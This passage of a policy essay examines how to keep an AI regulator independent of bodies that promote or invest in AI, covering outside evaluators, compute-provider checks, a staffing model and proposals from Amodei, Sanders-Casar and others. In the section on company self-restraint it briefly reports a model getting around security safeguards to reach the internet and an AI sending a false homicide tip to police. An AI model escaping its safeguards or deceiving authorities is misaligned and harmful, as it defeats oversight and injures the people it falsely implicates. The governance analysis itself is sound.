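A legislature can go further and create a regulator that ministers may not instruct. Carrigan and Poole list the common ways to protect its independence: a board instead of a single head, fixed terms, dismissal only for good cause, a balance of political parties, and funding from fees on the regulated companies. American lawyers mostly associate independence with protection from dismissal. Many researchers think self-funding matters more, because a regulator that lives on an annual budget has to please the politicians who approve it.

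Neither protection from dismissal nor funding from fees reliably secures a regulator's independence. The law allows a president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025 anyway. Fees are an unreliable source of income in an industry with so few leading companies. If four developers each supplied a quarter of an AI regulator's budget and one stopped paying, the regulator would lose a quarter of its staff. A levy on a wider group, such as everyone who runs a large data centre, would reduce the problem. Some researchers also fear that fees make it easier for industry to capture a regulator, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence to test that.

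Insulation also protects a bad regulator, since ministers cannot correct its mistakes and the public may find its decisions harder to follow. Carrigan and Poole see gains as well, because companies get steadier rules and staff have more reason to spend years learning a subject. Agencies led by career officials also tend to perform better than those led by political appointees, although appointees keep the work closer to what elected politicians want.

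#### An outside evaluator or auditor

Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The timing was sensitive because Anthropic first sold shares to the public that month. But investors may have welcomed evidence of faster progress, so the episode is a weak test of whether METR could publish something that hurt the company.

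METR can't stop a company from releasing a model, and a company that invited an evaluator in can ask it to leave. This voluntary arrangement costs the state almost nothing, which is part of its appeal.

Companies that rent out computing power could be another kind of outside check. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these firms keep records on their customers, verify what the customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. From billing and basic technical data, a provider could probably tell that a customer was training a very large model and how much computing power it had used. The provider would need to see the customer's code and data to confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test. Several of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI or have close partnerships with companies that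 do, so they would often be checking themselves or their partners.

Outsiders can also check the regulator, as Norway's Auditor General did over the Goliat oil field. A government that does not want a new AI regulator could still give its auditors the technical staff to examine its existing bodies.

### Testing whether a separation is real

Legal independence and actual independence often differ. Carrigan and Poole describe independence as a continuum and borrow an example from research on central banks, where economists judge a bank's actual independence by how much government debt it finances as well as by its statute. For an AI regulator, the answers to six practical questions are the useful signs of independence.

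| Question | Answer that suggests real separation | A case that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Different people share the power, and the head serves a fixed term | Trump's dismissal of a nuclear safety commissioner |
| Who pays? | A legislature, several years ahead, or a levy fixed in law | A senator's threat to cut the nuclear regulator's budget by a third |
| Who may publish findings? | The body itself, without permission | The Atomic Energy Commission's attempt to keep failed cooling tests quiet |
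| Who can stop a release? | A named body, under published rules | GPT-5.6, which several offices reviewed and none officially approved |
| Who votes any shares? | A body with no part in regulation | The Commerce Department's holding in Intel |
| Do the rules bind public users? | Yes, and the regulator can act against them | Germany's exemption of public authorities from data protection fines |

Few bodies would meet every criterion. Norway's Havtil depends on the energy ministry for its budget and goals, but it publishes its own risk study, has stopped production on a platform, and applies the same rules to Equinor as to private companies. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation does worse because it belongs to the department that holds the Intel shares, and it has no power of its own to stop a model.

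The right to publish is probably the most important, since it makes up for other weaknesses. A regulator that can't block a release can still warn legislators, customers and newspapers, and publicity brought down Statoil's board over Mongstad. A tester who finds a new method of attack can't safely publish the details, but can usually publish the conclusion.

Rules for government users are the hardest to get adopted, because the government would be restraining itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that Congress list sensitive areas of government and ban AI there by default. To use AI in one of them, the president would have to send Congress a plan describing the system, its guardrails, its authorised users and the changes officials could make to it. Congress would then vote on the plan as it would on any other bill. This would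 put the check outside the executive, but it would delay deployment, and a majority loyal to the president might approve any plan it received.

### Sixty specialists

A shortage of experts could make separation as hard in AI as it was in oil. Suppose a mid-sized country has 60 people (an invented number) who can judge frontier AI, and its government wants to set policy, regulate developers and invest in AI companies.

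Suppose a dangerous flaw in an AI model is equally likely to lie in any of five areas, such as cyberattack or biology. Covering one area takes five testers, who have an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it is there. Each body, whatever its size, also needs five of its specialists for management. A separate regulator acts on 90 per cent of the dangers it finds, while the head of a combined agency, who also has to answer for the state's AI investments, acts on 60 per cent.

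If the government creates three bodies of 20 people each, the regulator has 15 testers once managers are excluded, which is enough to cover three areas. Its chance of finding a flaw is three-fifths of 80 per cent, or 48 per cent, and its chance of both finding a flaw and acting on it is 43 per cent.

| Division of the 60 specialists | Areas tested | Finds the flaw | Finds it and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
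| One combined agency | 5 | 80% | 48% |
| Three bodies of 20 | 3 | 48% | 43% |
| A regulator of 30 and two other bodies of 15 | 5 | 80% | 72% |
| A shared technical unit of 30 and three bodies of 10 | 5 | 80% | 72% |

On these assumptions, an equal split is slightly worse than no split. The combined agency is safer as long as its head acts on more than 54 per cent of the dangers that testers find. If the head would suppress half of them, the independent regulator is safer, even though it is weaker.

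Giving the regulator half the specialists works much better, but it leaves the policy and investment bodies with ten specialists each, after subtracting managers, and no testers. They may then have to rely on developers for technical advice. If the three bodies share a technical unit, they can all use the same 25 testers, and the regulator still makes its own decisions.

A technical unit shared by the three bodies needs its own rules. The regulator should have first call on the testers' time, so that the investment body can't pull them off a safety evaluation to appraise a company on a tight deadline. The unit should send its findings to all three bodies at once. The investment body should not appoint the unit's head, or the goal conflict will return through the technical staff.

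The government could also keep everyone together and separate the roles later, as the advice to build capacity first suggests. Suppose the country gains six specialists a year. The combined agency would have 90 after five years, and splitting it equally would create a regulator of 30, which could cover all five areas. But if the three bodies were separate from the start and each gained two people a year, the regulator would also have 30 people after five years. After three years it would have 26, cover four areas and act on 58 per cent of flaws, compared with 48 per cent for the combined agency. Waiting would therefore lead to action on more flaws for about three years and fewer after that.

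The case for waiting is stronger if one large body trains people faster than three small ones, and it may well do so. Newcomers learn from experienced colleagues, and Uganda's separate bodies took staff from the ministry that had trained them. But an agency of 90 with a record of successful investments would be in a strong position to resist a split, as Algeria's Sonatrach was. A government that prefers to wait could write the date of the split into the law that creates the agency and start training its auditors immediately.

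### Current proposals

#### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous AI deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law with five elements and rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the rest. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as in bank supervision. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one,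 and could not train or deploy models whose safety had fallen behind their abilities.

The plan is more about what a regulator could do than where it would sit. A testing agency inside the Commerce Department could at best be walled off from the rest of the department, while a licensed private tester would be outside the government but dependent on it for a licence. Evaluators who work among a company's staff would see far more than visiting inspectors. They might also grow close to the people they watch, as American inspectors did at Lake Charles, so the government would need to rotate them.

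Amodei also wants checks that don't depend on any federal agency. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with AI legislation. A state attorney general or a judge doesn't answer to the commerce secretary, so these provisions would add separation even if the federal regulator had little independence. Mowshowitz, a critic who thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", agrees with Amodei on both points.

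#### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a cabinet-level agency for AI. The agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of those abilities, and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". A board of experts would advise the agency. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models.

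The agency would have no duty to promote AI, which removes the most obvious goal conflict, and its head would rank equally with the commerce secretary. But the president can dismiss cabinet members at will, so this would put the roles under different cabinet members without making the agency independent of the government. In the Sanders-Casar summary, the advisory board has a say in scientific and technical questions but cannot overrule the agency's head.

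The pause would cost developers money every week until the new agency finished writing its rules, so they would press it to finish early and to be lenient. The pause would also give them a reason to want Congress to fund the agency properly.

#### Self-government by the companies

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an October Axios column, describes the opposite approach, a voluntary structure in which companies would regulate themselves and possibly each other. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company were working on different versions of it, and President Trump had endorsed the basic framework.

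Such a structure would sit outside government but still combine the roles. Companies would set the pace of development, police it and profit from it, so each would be something like a combined agency in private hands. Some also plan to share their wealth with the public. Anthropic, for example, has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. If such funds grow, more people will gain from the companies' success and fewer may want them restrained.

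Self-restraint has had some effect. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests that competition limits how far a company will restrain itself voluntarily.

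The White House has also made some demands of AI companies. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, officials declared that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies. As with Commerce's voluntary testing scheme, companies had to guess what was voluntary and what was required.

#### Private regulators with a public licence

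Other proposals leave the technical work to private bodies but let the state decide who may do it. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested a version that would be voluntary for developers. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify those who took part, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

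Private regulators could pay enough to hire scarce specialists, which a country with only 60 of them might welcome. But regulators that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient with them, so the state would need enough experts of its own to identify lenient regulators and withdraw their licences. Otherwise it would depend on the private regulators' judgement, as the American aviation authority depended on the judgement of Boeing's staff.

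Ball's proposal also conflicts with Amodei's position on liability. A certificate that blocks lawsuits would make the certifier's judgement final, even when a court might have found it mistaken. But few companies would have a reason to volunteer without a reward of this kind.

### The case against a separate regulator

Some specialists have preferred to keep promotion and risk management in one department. Heim and colleagues wanted the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, to run their scheme for overseeing computing power. In the same year, a group of senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department. Commerce already ran export controls and had contacts with the companies, and President Biden had told it, in his executive order on AI, to collect information on foreign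 customers who trained powerful models. Officials who know what a rule will cost an industry may also write better rules.

This is a good argument for starting in Commerce, but a weaker one for staying there. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which shows how little protection a scheme has if it rests on one president's instructions to a department. A statute could have preserved the scheme, whichever agency Congress put the staff in.

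Others object to creating any AI regulator. In September 2026 the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to apply each sector's existing rules instead, according to the trade site Forkast. Howard Lutnick, whose department would lose influence to a new regulator, co-hosted the meeting. The advice makes sense for many uses of AI, since a medicines regulator understands hospitals better than a general AI office would, but it works badly for a model that can write cyberattacks, because that danger arises before anyone has used the model in a particular sector.

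The fear of capture is harder to answer. A central regulator of frontier AI would deal with a handful of rich companies that know more than it does and can offer its staff better pay. Strict rules might also suit those companies by keeping smaller rivals out. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework because it treats the biggest developers as indispensable partners when they should be regulated parties. It also notes that there is no agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself. A regulator enforcing a waiting period would have to get much of its evidence from the companies subject to it.

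Separating the regulator from ministers would not solve this and might make it worse by leaving the companies as its main contact. Better protections would bring in other sources of information, such as rivals' tests, outside evaluators with the right to publish, and lawsuits that force companies to disclose documents. Exemptions for small developers would also make strict rules less useful to large ones. Leaving the work in an existing department would not avoid capture either, since companies lobby departments too, and a commerce secretary trying to sell American AI abroad has his own reasons to listen to them.
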